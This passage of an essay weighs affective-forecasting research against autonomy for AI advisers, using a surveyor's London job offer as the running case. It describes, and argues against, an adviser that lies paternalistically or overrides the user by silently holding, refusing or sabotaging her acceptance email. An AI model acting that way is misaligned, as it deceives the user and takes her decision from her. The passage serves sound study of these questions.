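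Kazeev and Phan's treatment of honesty matters for miswanting because an adviser graded on how people's lives turned out, rather than on their approval, would learn that some lies help. In one of the paper's examples, overstating a treatment's chances of success gets more patients to take it. Similarly, an adviser graded on the surveyor's mood next year might exaggerate the London commute to keep her in Aberdeen. Kazeev and Phan call this kind of paternalism the mirror image of flattery, because flattery deceives people for their approval and paternalism deceives them for their benefit. They forbid both. The system may choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, but it may not make anything up.

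They are less clear about what counts as success. The user's goal determines which outcome to measure. If the surveyor's goal is a job in London, the adviser has succeeded on the day she signs the contract, but if her goal is to stop feeling flat, the same advice has failed a year later. The adviser cannot work out which goal is hers from standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For training, Kazeev and Phan suggest that systems learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, so their proposal keeps informed preferences as a target, but with constraints.

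### Opportunities instead of corrected preferences

Robert Sugden, who wrote with Kahneman in 2005 about measuring experience, has defended a very different view, most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He criticises economists who find that people choose inconsistently and then try to work out what they would have preferred without the errors. In a 2016 article, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux considered a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the counter displays them. They imagined a version of this customer with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Knowing that the display sways him would not tell him whether he prefers cake, and neither choice would involve a mistake in reasoning, so there may be no corrected preference to uncover.

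The cafeteria example raises Velleman's problem about presentation again, and it is a good argument against assuming that every choice has a true preference behind it. It is a weaker argument against correcting miswanting, because the customer need not believe anything false about the cake, whereas the surveyor does believe something false about London.

Sugden addresses his proposal to the people themselves rather than to a planner, who would need to know what is good for them to make them better off. He argues that each person has an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want. If a set of options A contains everything in a set B, then A gives at least as much opportunity as B, however inconsistent or changeable the person's preferences are. The rule cannot rank two sets when each contains something the other lacks. It can still guide an adviser, which might ask the London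 firm for a three-month trial, or ask the surveyor's present employer to hold her job open. Either would add to her options without taking one away, and the adviser does not need to know how she will feel.

One objection is that extra options can hurt people who misjudge them. A seller may even design an option to profit from the misjudgement, as when a gym sells annual memberships to people who will rarely go. Sugden relies on the idea that a person can take responsibility for all their choices, past and future, and not wish that somebody had restricted their options. Most people probably do feel that way about careers and holidays, but someone who took out a ruinous loan during a personal crisis seems less likely to.

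The older case against paternalism also starts from the person's right to decide. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, to make their life go better. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives several reasons against it, which miswanting affects in different ways.

One of Mill's reasons for opposing interference in private life is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Research on affective forecasting counts directly against this, at least for future feelings. Another is that when society does interfere, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Whether that holds for an AI adviser depends on how good its forecasts are. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, not because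 it is the best in itself. Findings about forecasting don't affect that claim, so the surveyor could still be the right person to decide whether to go to London, even if their forecast about it is wrong.

Mill allowed one exception that seems to fit miswanting. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Similarly, one could say that the surveyor does not desire to be just as flat in London as she was in Aberdeen. But Mill limited the exception to certain harm. Where there is only a danger, he thought others should warn the man and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited to think properly. The surveyor's adviser knows only a probability and has a whole evening to explain it, so by Mill's standard the adviser should warn her and let her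 decide.

### When the forecast and the wish disagree

Suppose the adviser can send emails for her. On a Tuesday night she tells it to accept the London offer, and the firm wants an answer by Friday. The adviser estimates, from the experience of similar people, a 70 per cent chance that she will be no happier after a year.

It could tell her the figure, where it came from and how closely those people resemble her, then send the email if she still wanted it sent. This respects her decision and may improve it. Since the wording could sway her, it should probably say both that 70 per cent were no happier and that nearly a third were happier.

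The system could go further and recommend that she stay, or that she try London for a month first. Recommending requires more than informing because the system has to weigh her mood against her father's care and her wish to work on large buildings, so it should ask about them first. A recommendation leaves the choice with her, but a system that is very persuasive, or that repeats itself every evening until Friday, can wear her down without preventing her from choosing otherwise.

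The adviser could hold the email until morning. If her excitement is partly relief about her father's good news from the hospital, a night's sleep may well separate the two. But waiting will do little to change a belief she has held for a year. How much she loses by waiting depends on the deadline. If her answer is due on Friday, she loses almost nothing, but if the offer lapses at midnight, holding the email until morning turns down the job on her behalf. If the adviser holds the email without telling her, it also deceives her.

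Finally, it could override her by refusing to send the email or by declining the offer. It could also do this less openly, by writing a half-hearted acceptance or never showing her the advertisement. An adviser that aimed only at her feelings and trusted its forecast would have a reason to do any of these.

The 70 per cent figure makes overriding look safer than it is. Suppose a hundred people in her position all want to go, and the forecast is right: 70 would be no happier in London and 30 would be. Suppose also that 30 of the 70 have other good reasons to move, like her father's care, so that moving is a mistake for only 40 people. An adviser that does as it is told lets all 40 make that mistake. An adviser that overrides everyone stops those 40 but also wrongly stops the other 60. If informing them instead persuades half of the 40 to stay and wrongly puts off five of the others, 25 people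 end up with the wrong outcome, the fewest of the three. The numbers are invented, and different ones could favour a different response. But even an accurate forecast of how someone will feel can be a poor guide to what she ought to do. The adviser could do better by finding out who has other reasons to move, but it would have to ask them, and anyone it can ask can also decide for herself.

If the surveyor had consented in advance, by saying in January, "Don't let me resign from anything late at night," then holding the email until morning would carry out her own instruction. This is what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by authorising a system to serve one's longer-term goals. They leave open when a system may resist a user who has given no such permission. Even with permission, the case is awkward if she cancels the instruction at eleven o'clock on Tuesday night. Sugden's argument supports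 honouring the cancellation. Someone who thinks that people can bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, would keep to the January instruction.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have written about this conflict. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that two of the five values are human agency and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to people's circumstances and to professional norms.

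Mowshowitz quotes the passage of the Spec that comes closest to the surveyor's case. The passage warns against both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully, and it may raise these things when appropriate. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

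In effect, OpenAI uses informed preference to guide what the model says and the user's actual decision to guide what it does. That combination avoids many of the objections to informed preference as a target, because a wrong guess about what the surveyor would want if better informed leads to an unnecessary remark rather than a lost job. OpenAI's example of someone who might regret sending an angry email is an easy case, since the sender will often regret it by the next morning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The London job is a hard case, because sleeping on the decision won't show the surveyor what next year will be like.

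Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives well-being a more prominent place. Under it, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should not flatter them or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection. Endorsement on reflection is a test of informed preference, and the constitution also applies it to whether someone who asks for code would rather learn to write it. The constitution also sets a standard for Claude's role, based on what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Such a professional points out when a plan looks mistaken and respects the client's final decision. When a lawful activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

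Under both documents, the surveyor's adviser should behave much like Yudkowsky's helpful friend, who gives a warning and then accepts the decision. They provide much less guidance on how confident a model should be in its forecast before it raises the subject unasked. To be useful to the surveyor on the night of the offer, an adviser must be willing to question her choices, but it would be unbearable if it questioned every purchase and holiday. When it should speak up depends on how often people's forecasts are wrong, and by how much.

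## How large people's errors about their future feelings are

People are usually right about whether an event will please or upset them, and they are fairly good at predicting how they will feel when they think about it. They are worse at predicting how much it will change their general mood weeks or months later. The surveyor was predicting her general mood when she expected London to end a year of feeling flat.

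### The classic studies

The best-known evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (1998), in which Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues reported six studies of bad events. In two of them, they compared people's predictions of their general happiness some time after a setback with reports from others who had already been through it. According to Wilson and Gilbert's (2005) summary, people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a relationship ended, and university teachers overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure (a permanent post). The other four studies concerned an election defeat, unflattering personality feedback, a newspaper story about a child's death and a rejection by an employer.

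In *Focalism* (2000), Wilson and colleagues asked college football fans to predict how happy they would be in the days after their team won or lost. The game's outcome affected the fans less than they had expected. In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed students whose university was about to place them by lottery in a residence for three years. The students expected the building they got to affect their happiness a good deal, but its effect was much smaller. The lottery makes this result more convincing, because students in the popular buildings should not have differed beforehand from students in the unpopular ones.

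To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the gap between the average forecast and the average report by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, an effect of 1 means that people's forecasts were two points too extreme on average. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) calculated effects of 0.69 for the tenure study, 0.71 and 1.10 for the football studies and about 1 for the housing studies. The effect for the break-up study was −0.10, which means no overestimate. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson and Gilbert's summary, and it suggests that the size of an effect can depend heavily on which of a study's numbers one uses.

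People might exaggerate their forecasts on questionnaires without believing them, but Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment that makes this less likely. Students competed for a hypothetical date and either predicted how they would feel about the result or reported how they felt after hearing it. Those who made predictions correctly expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, but they overestimated the difference. The researchers also offered the students a herbal drug that would supposedly lift their mood. Students imagining a loss asked for a larger dose than students who had just lost, so they were ready to act on their mistaken forecast.

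*Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022) reviews a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale within a year. It rose by about 15, so they were right to want the transplant but overestimated how much it would help. Afterwards they also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so many of them may never have noticed that the operation had helped less than they expected.

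Forecasts about living with an illness can be even less accurate. In the study by Riis and colleagues, people on kidney dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on average, on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. The healthy people predicted they would average −0.4 on dialysis, and the patients predicted they would average 1.2 if they were well. Both groups expected health to make a much larger difference to mood than the 0.1 points between their actual ratings.

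### Concentrating on one event and forgetting how people cope

Psychologists usually give two reasons for these errors. One is focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event and forget everything else that will be going on at the time. The football fans overestimated how much they would think about the game, which helped explain why they overestimated its effect on their happiness. When Wilson and colleagues had fans first fill in a diary of how they would spend the days after the game, including classes, meals and time with friends, the fans' forecasts became more moderate but were still too extreme.

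Schkade and Kahneman (1998) ran a study that is closer to the surveyor's case. They asked people in California and the Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives, and the two groups gave nearly the same answer. Yet both expected Californians to be about 0.6 of a point more satisfied on an eleven-point scale. Californians did like their weather better, but it mattered less to their lives than either group assumed. The surveyor could make the same mistake if she compared London and Aberdeen on theatres and salaries, which differ a lot, and forgot the many hours she would spend much the same way in either city.

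The housing lottery shows a related error. The buildings differed a lot physically and much less in their social life. The students told Dunn and colleagues that social life mattered more to their happiness than physical features did, but they gave more weight to physical features when predicting how happy they would be in each building. So people can know what makes them happy and still neglect it when they compare options, because they focus on the differences that are easiest to see.

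The other reason is immune neglect. Gilbert and colleagues used the term "psychological immune system" for the ways in which people soften bad news, for example by deciding that the job was never right for them. People mostly do this without noticing, so they leave it out of their forecasts. The Happier Lives Institute cites a finding that people whose bowel operation could later be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than people whose operation was permanent. Those with the permanent change had no reversal to wait for, and they seem to have come to terms with it better.

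But people do not get used to everything, and they can be wrong about what they will get used to. Strong distress tends to fade faster than mild distress, which may be too slight to trigger much coping. In a study that the Institute cites, people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical disabilities. In another, respondents expected people to adapt more easily to depression than to paraplegia. The reverse is usually true, because depression is so often on a person's mind. If the surveyor's commute annoys her a little every day, she could easily underestimate how much it will bother her.

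Coping applies mainly to bad events, so if it is a separate cause of error, people should overestimate bad feelings more reliably than good ones. The recent results listed by Patel and Urry (2024) in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* fit this prediction. Of the 21 results on bad feelings, 16 are overestimates and two are underestimates. The results on good feelings include six of each. The comparison is rough, because some of the results on good feelings concern bad events such as an election loss. But it suggests that an adviser should be quicker to question the surveyor's fear of being lonely in London than her hope of enjoying the work.

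### Whether people misunderstood the question

Levine and colleagues argued that researchers had exaggerated the errors by the way they asked about feelings. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will be in general a few days later. After the election, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that most people misread the first question and predict how happy they will be *about the result*. If so, researchers are comparing a forecast of one thing with a report of another, and the two will seldom match.

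They tested this on the 2008 American presidential election, analysing the answers of 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how they would feel just after an Obama victory. One to three days after he won, a randomly chosen half reported how happy they were in general, and the rest reported how happy they were about his election.

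Among students who reported on their happiness in general, Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted (an effect of 0.48) and McCain's supporters were much less unhappy than they had predicted (1.44). Among those who reported on their feelings about the election itself, McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly better than they had predicted. Forecasts and reports correlated at 0.89 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) when the reports were about the election, and at 0.30 when they were about happiness in general.

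The 0.89 correlation somewhat overstates how well students predicted their feelings, because it combines both candidates' supporters. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 out of nine and McCain's about 3, so anyone who knew only whom a student supported could have predicted the student's report fairly well. But both correlations combine the two groups, so the difference between them is still good evidence that people predict their feelings about an event much better than their general mood.

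Levine and colleagues then asked 99 other students how they had understood the general question. Between 75 and 81 per cent, depending on the wording, said they thought it was about the election. Those who misread it also predicted more happiness.

In another experiment, psychology students predicted how happy they would be in the week after receiving an exam grade, and 77 per cent then got a lower grade than they had expected. Disappointed students who had answered the usual question were happier than they had predicted by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. The researchers clarified the question for a second group by first asking how the students would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. The disappointed students in this group were off by only 0.63 points.

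The question therefore seems to have caused about two-thirds of the error in the exam study. The rest was a real overestimate of how much a bad grade would lower students' mood. When students in the second group predicted how they would feel about the grade itself, their average forecast was close to correct.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. Across all of them, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, but the error depended on how and when the researchers asked about the feelings that people actually had:

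| What people reported | When | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 |

Only the 0.80 differed reliably from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, used a faulty scheme to classify the rest, miscoded some of them, and averaged together experimental conditions designed to produce opposite effects. When they excluded conditions meant to reduce the error, the figure for delayed reports about an event rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Recoding several studies raised the figure for immediate reports about an event from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Wilson and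 Gilbert also thought focalism could explain the experiments, because people who expect an event to affect them strongly may therefore read a general question as being about the event.

Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They pointed out that even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the error was still largest for delayed reports of general feeling. They also objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded a few studies without applying the same rules to all the studies. Two of their findings count against the explanation from focalism. Students who thought the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, and students who answered the clarified question about grades did not expect to think about their grades any less.

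Part of the disagreement was about whether a two-minute gap counts as a delay. To settle it, Levine and colleagues repeated the 1998 study of the newspaper story about a child's death. People who read only a summary predicted that they would rate how bad they felt after reading the whole story at 4.9 out of nine. People who did read it gave ratings of 4.3 immediately, 3.4 after two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.9 after a neutral two-minute video.

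Levine and colleagues rightly took this to show that even a short distraction changes what a study measures. But the result also supports Wilson and Gilbert's broader claim. If so much of the distress fades during a two-minute video, someone who correctly predicts how they will feel at first may still badly overestimate their distress over the rest of the day.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They still disagreed about how well people predict how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event, and few studies had measured that directly.

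The surveyor wanted to be in London because she believed it would change how she felt most of the time. She wasn't answering a survey question, so ambiguous wording can't explain her mistake.

### Strength, frequency and mood

*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) measured the different kinds of forecast separately in the same people. In one study, 643 students predicted how strongly they would feel about an exam grade two days after receiving it, how often they would feel that way and how much the grade would affect their mood. On nine-point scales, they overestimated strength by 0.36, frequency by 1.16 and the effect on mood by 0.55. With the usual ambiguous question, the error was 2.02.

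The other study followed 706 people through the 2016 presidential election. Lench and colleagues counted only those who thought one candidate's victory would be good and the other's bad. On average, these people predicted the strength of their feelings about Donald Trump's victory almost exactly. But they overestimated the share of the day they would spend feeling that way by about 14 percentage points.

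They also overestimated how much of the day they would spend in a correspondingly good or bad mood. This error grew from about 8 percentage points in the week of the election to 18 points three weeks later, because they had not allowed for their mood recovering as they got used to the result. If the same pattern holds for a move to another city, the surveyor's forecast for her first week in London should be more accurate than her forecast for the following spring.

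People who overestimated how often they would think about the election also tended to overestimate its effect on their mood, as we would expect from focalism. The surveyor may correctly predict that she will be delighted whenever she remembers that she works in London, but overestimate how often she will remember it.

### The right level and the right order

An average forecast can be correct even when most individual forecasts are wrong. In the 2016 study, the average error in predicting the strength of feeling was only 0.04 of a point, but the errors had a standard deviation of 1.78, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. An adviser that knew only the average could not tell whether the surveyor would overestimate or underestimate.

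Researchers distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Absolute accuracy means getting the level right. Someone who predicts a happiness of 80 out of 100 but feels 60 is off by 20 points. Relative accuracy means getting the order right, so that higher predictions go with stronger feelings. If that person usually feels about 50, they were right to expect to be happier than usual, even though they overestimated by how much.

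Mathieu and Gosling (2012) combined earlier studies and concluded that people are poor at predicting how happy they will be, but better at predicting who will be happier than whom. Even so, the average correlation across 16 studies was only 0.28. If people's answers follow a bell curve, this means that when two people make forecasts, the one who predicts more happiness will turn out to be the happier of the two about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

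Most of these correlations compare different people facing the same event. The surveyor has to compare different futures for one person, and for that it is more useful to follow the same people over many days. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, did this with 209 adults in Australia. Each evening for a week, the participants predicted how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Nine times a day they reported how they felt at that moment, and each evening they also rated the day as a whole. Before the week began, they had predicted how they would feel over the whole of it. On average, their forecasts were too high or too low by this many points:

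| Forecast | Compared with reports in the moment | Compared with ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good feelings tomorrow | 3.3 too high | 2.1 too high |
| Bad feelings tomorrow | 5.7 too high | No reliable error |
| Good feelings next week | 3.3 too high | No reliable error |
| Bad feelings next week | 16.0 too high | 8.1 too high |

People predict their feelings for the next day with only small errors, but their error about the next week's bad feelings is not small. They remembered the week as worse than they had found it at the time, so their forecasts look about twice as accurate when compared with their memories as when compared with their experience. An adviser that aims at how life feels should use what people reported at the time, which shows the larger error.

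The participants' forecasts predicted differences between people well. Someone whose forecasts of good feelings were 10 points higher than another person's typically felt about 8 points better. This is fairly easy, because a cheerful person can expect to be cheerful tomorrow without knowing anything about tomorrow. The participants were less good at predicting which of their own days would be better. When someone predicted a day 10 points better than their own average, it turned out about 2.6 points better.

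Forecasts about particular events were more accurate. In a second study, 69 people spent two weeks naming, each morning, the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicting how it would make them feel. In the evening, they reported how it had made them feel. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their bad feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their good feelings by 0.15. When they expected an event to be one point worse than usual for them, it was about half a point worse than usual.

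The second study was small, and the evening survey asked people to recall the event rather than report on it as it happened, which may have brought their reports closer to their forecasts. Still, these results give little support to the view that people are hopeless at predicting their feelings. If an adviser warned the surveyor about every dental appointment and difficult meeting, it would usually be correcting an error too small to matter.

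People sometimes expect too little. Lench and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger. People also underestimate their reactions when an experience includes something vivid they did not picture beforehand, such as the smell of baking. The surveyor might undervalue some evenings in London because she has not yet met the people she would spend them with.

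### Which forecasts people rely on when they choose

A forecasting error can spoil a choice only if the person relies on that forecast. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, studied 178 medical students in California who were about to learn where they would spend the next three to seven years in training. In the United States, a central service matches students with hospital training programmes using both sides' rankings. When asked which predictions had mattered in ranking the programmes, the students said they had relied more on how strongly they expected to feel than on how often or how long they expected to feel that way. Students who had chosen universities gave similar answers in a second study.

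The medical students also predicted how they would feel on an evening in the week after the result. Their predictions of how strongly happy they would feel were off by an average of 0.89 points on a nine-point scale, but overall they did not tend to predict too high or too low. They expected to be in a happy mood for about 69 per cent of the day and were in one for about 62 per cent. Those who got a programme they had ranked lower made larger errors.

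This is mildly reassuring, since people seem to rely most on the forecasts they make best. But the students predicted how they would feel about the news, not what life as a junior doctor would be like, which is closer to what the surveyor needs to know about London.

Carlson and colleagues asked the students how satisfied they were with their programmes three months after they started. Those who had accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the news tended to be more satisfied, but so did those who had been wrong about how often they would feel happy. How highly a student had ranked the programme made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the forecasts. The rankings may have been poor guides to satisfaction, or the programmes may have been about equally good, since students rank only programmes they would be willing to attend. Together, these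 factors explained only about 8 per cent of the differences in satisfaction.

Carlson and colleagues also cite studies in which people's satisfaction with their lives depended more on how often they felt happy than on how intensely. If that is right, people choose largely by how strong a feeling will be, which they predict well, but their satisfaction afterwards depends more on how often they have it, which they tend to overestimate. The surveyor would make this mistake if she chose London for the thrill of seeing a finished bridge, which she might feel twice a year.

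In their 2013 reply, Levine and colleagues defended choosing by the strongest feelings. They gave the example of parents who have lost a child. Years later, the parents' general mood may be much as it was before, but that would not lead them to let their other children play in traffic. This is obviously right, but it does not show that the parents should go by a forecast of their worst moments. They keep their children out of the road because they love them, and would do so even if they knew their own grief would be mild. The example suggests that some important choices depend little on predictions of one's own feelings, so errors in those predictions do these choices little harm.

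The best-established error is therefore that people thinking about a single striking event overestimate how much it will affect their general mood days or weeks afterwards. Researchers have found this repeatedly with elections, exams and football games, which they study partly because the dates are known and forecasts can be collected beforehand. There is much less evidence about moving house, changing careers or getting married. The tenure, transplant and housing studies suggest that people overestimate the effects of larger changes too, but an adviser cannot use them to predict how far off any one person will be.

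They also suggest that people's usual mistake is about how much their feelings will change, rather than whether they will improve or worsen. The transplant patients got about three-fifths of the improvement they had hoped for. If the surveyor's hopes for London were inflated to the same degree, she would still be somewhat happier there, and she would be right to go unless the drawbacks of moving outweighed the smaller gain. Whether she picks the wrong city depends on whether she overrates London more than she overrates Aberdeen.

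An adviser that knew this research would have little reason to doubt that she would be proud to work on large buildings, but good reason to raise doubts when she says that London will stop her feeling flat for good. There she is predicting her general mood far into the future, based on a single change that she has been thinking about for months.

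## Whether those errors would survive full information

By definition, an informed preference does not rest on a false forecast. But the surveyor's wish to live in London may rest on more than a forecast, and people who know a life well can still disagree about how good it is. For either reason, she could still want the wrong thing after hearing the facts.

A simple model separates the forecast from the rest of a want. Suppose a person values an option at

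V = wH + u,

where H is how the option will really make them feel, w is how much they care about that, and u is everything else they care about, such as other people's welfare. When they choose, they don't know H, so they use a forecast, H + e, in which e is the error. Their current preference then depends on w(H + e) + u, and their informed preference on wH + u. The difference is w × e, and that is all the correction removes.

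A forecasting error therefore matters only to the extent that the person cares about the feeling. Someone who means to keep a promise however it feels has a w of zero for that choice, and can misjudge the feeling badly without choosing wrongly. Correcting the forecast also leaves u unchanged. A hedonist ranks options by H alone, so informed preference can still differ from hedonism because of u, even when the forecasts are right. If u were the same for every option, and the person cared at all about their feelings, both would always rank the options the same way.

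### When exaggeration changes a choice

Suppose the surveyor moves to London and has to choose between a flat by the river and a plain one further out. She expects each to give her twice as much pleasure as it will. Her w is 1, and u is minus the amount she minds, for her father's sake, that he loses the care the rent would otherwise have paid for. Any guilt she would feel about this belongs in H.

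| | River flat | Plain flat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling she expects | 12 | 6 |
| Feeling she will have | 6 | 3 |
| Cost | 5 | 1 |
| Value on her forecast | 7 | 5 |
| True value | 1 | 2 |

She chooses the river flat, by 7 to 5, although the plain flat is better for her by 2 to 1. An adviser aiming at her informed preference would recommend the plain one.

An adviser that counted only feelings would recommend the river flat whether it used her forecasts (12 against 6) or the truth (6 against 3), because doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. Someone who cared only about feelings could have this bias and never choose wrongly because of it. The bias hurts the surveyor because she weighs her feelings against her father's care and exaggerates only the feelings. She acts as if she cared about her own pleasure twice as much as she does, and learning the truth moves her away from the hedonist's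 choice.

The exaggeration changes her choice only when the river flat's extra cost lies between the real gain and the one she expects. The river flat will feel better than the plain one by 3, but she expects it to feel better by 6. If it cost 2 more, she would be right to take it, and if it cost 7 more, she would turn it down despite her forecast. It costs 4 more, so she takes it when she shouldn't.

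Partial information may not help her. If she learned enough to lose half of her exaggeration, she would expect 9 from the river flat and 4.5 from the plain one, and would still choose the river flat, by 4 to 3.5. She would switch only after losing two-thirds of it. The football fans who filled in a diary before predicting their feelings made more moderate forecasts, but these were still too extreme. An improvement like that might leave many choices unchanged.

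Hedonists can ignore forecasting errors only if the errors leave the options in the right order. Suppose a noisy bar under the river flat would lower how the surveyor would actually feel living there from 6 to 2, and she had not thought of the bar. An adviser that counted only feelings would then need to correct her forecast too.

### Whether people care only about how they will feel

If u were always zero, nobody would have to choose between informed preference and hedonism. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether u is always zero. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. In one pair, one job paid $80,000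 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed about six hours of sleep.

Most participants answered both questions, so a person's errors about future feelings affect both of their answers. If someone picks the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other, a bad forecast cannot explain the mismatch.

The answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. When they disagreed, they usually did so in one direction:

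| Choice | Who answered | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
| Being near friends or more income | Denver patients | 14% | 2% |
| Short commute or low rent | Denver patients | 11% | 5% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

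The students' percentages leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

Benjamin and colleagues included the choice between fruits as a check, since people probably care only about enjoying the fruit. In that case, the option people said they would choose almost always matched the one they expected to make them happier. The two answers matched least in the decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. In all seven pairs where one option offered more money, people chose that option more often than they expected it to make them happier.

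The students also said how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, explaining 38 per cent of the variation, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 41 per cent. But in the choice between an interest and a career, adding them raised the variation explained from 24 to 37 per cent. The ones that mattered most overall were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. In the model, this means that w is large and u is not zero.

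A hedonist can reply that these people were choosing badly. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have argued that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to easily counted things like salaries. If so, some of what looks like u is a mistake in reasoning, and an informed preference would not contain it. But only 7 per cent of the students said that any such mismatch in their answers was a mistake, and 23 per cent thought they would regret one. Weak self-control doesn't explain the results either, because the other factors still mattered when the researchers used what people would *want* themselves to choose.

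The study makes it unlikely that correcting everyone's forecasts would lead them to choose only for happiness, though all the choices were hypothetical and people may like to think of themselves as caring about purpose. When asked about friends and income, one in seven of the Denver patients chose the option they expected to make them less happy. The surveyor would be doing the same if she expected to be happier in Aberdeen and still chose London.

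### Losses that hurt less than people expect

In other choices, the mistake may be mostly in the forecast. Many people refuse a 50-50 bet unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and it would make sense if a loss really felt about twice as bad as an equal gain felt good.

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin to decide whether each student won another $5 or lost $3. Most people in an earlier test had been unwilling to take this bet. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later.

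The researchers asked some of the students what they expected to think about after the toss. Those who lost consoled themselves more easily than they had foreseen. About 63 per cent of them had expected to think about their disappointment, but only about 29 per cent did. Three-quarters thought about the $2 they still had, which only about 42 per cent had expected.

These were small sums, and the students had received the money minutes earlier. Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses hurt more than equal gains please. Merkle (2019), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, found a similar pattern among British investors with their own money at stake between 2008 and 2010. They were about 2.2 times as sensitive to losses as to gains when rating the returns they expected, but about 1.2 times as sensitive when rating returns they had already experienced.

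The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Someone offered a 50% chance each of winning £150 or losing £100 will refuse if they go only by their feelings and weigh losses 2.2 times as heavily as gains, because the loss counts as 220 against a gain of 150. At 1.2 times, the loss counts as 120 and they should accept. An adviser that aimed at this person's informed preference would tell them to take the bet, provided they could afford to lose.

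It is less certain that the person would want to take the bet after hearing why. Kermer and colleagues did not explain their findings to the students and then offer the bet again. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's loss aversion when they choose is unrelated to how happy they are after gains and losses. One would expect this if loss aversion came from a bad forecast, but also if some people recoil from losing without forecasting anything. A better forecast would not change those people's choice.

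People may not learn from experience either. According to Kermer and colleagues, people mostly console themselves without noticing, so they don't learn that they will do it again. To learn from an earlier loss, they would have to see that it was similar to the one they now face, try to recall how they felt, and recall it correctly. People who suffer many losses of the same kind in a short time may learn faster, but few people move to a new city often enough for that.

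### Wanting without expecting to like

Some wants do not seem to depend on a forecast. *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) distinguishes Gilbert and Wilson's miswanting from what it calls irrational miswanting, in which a person pursues something more strongly than their own forecast justifies and may even expect not to like it.

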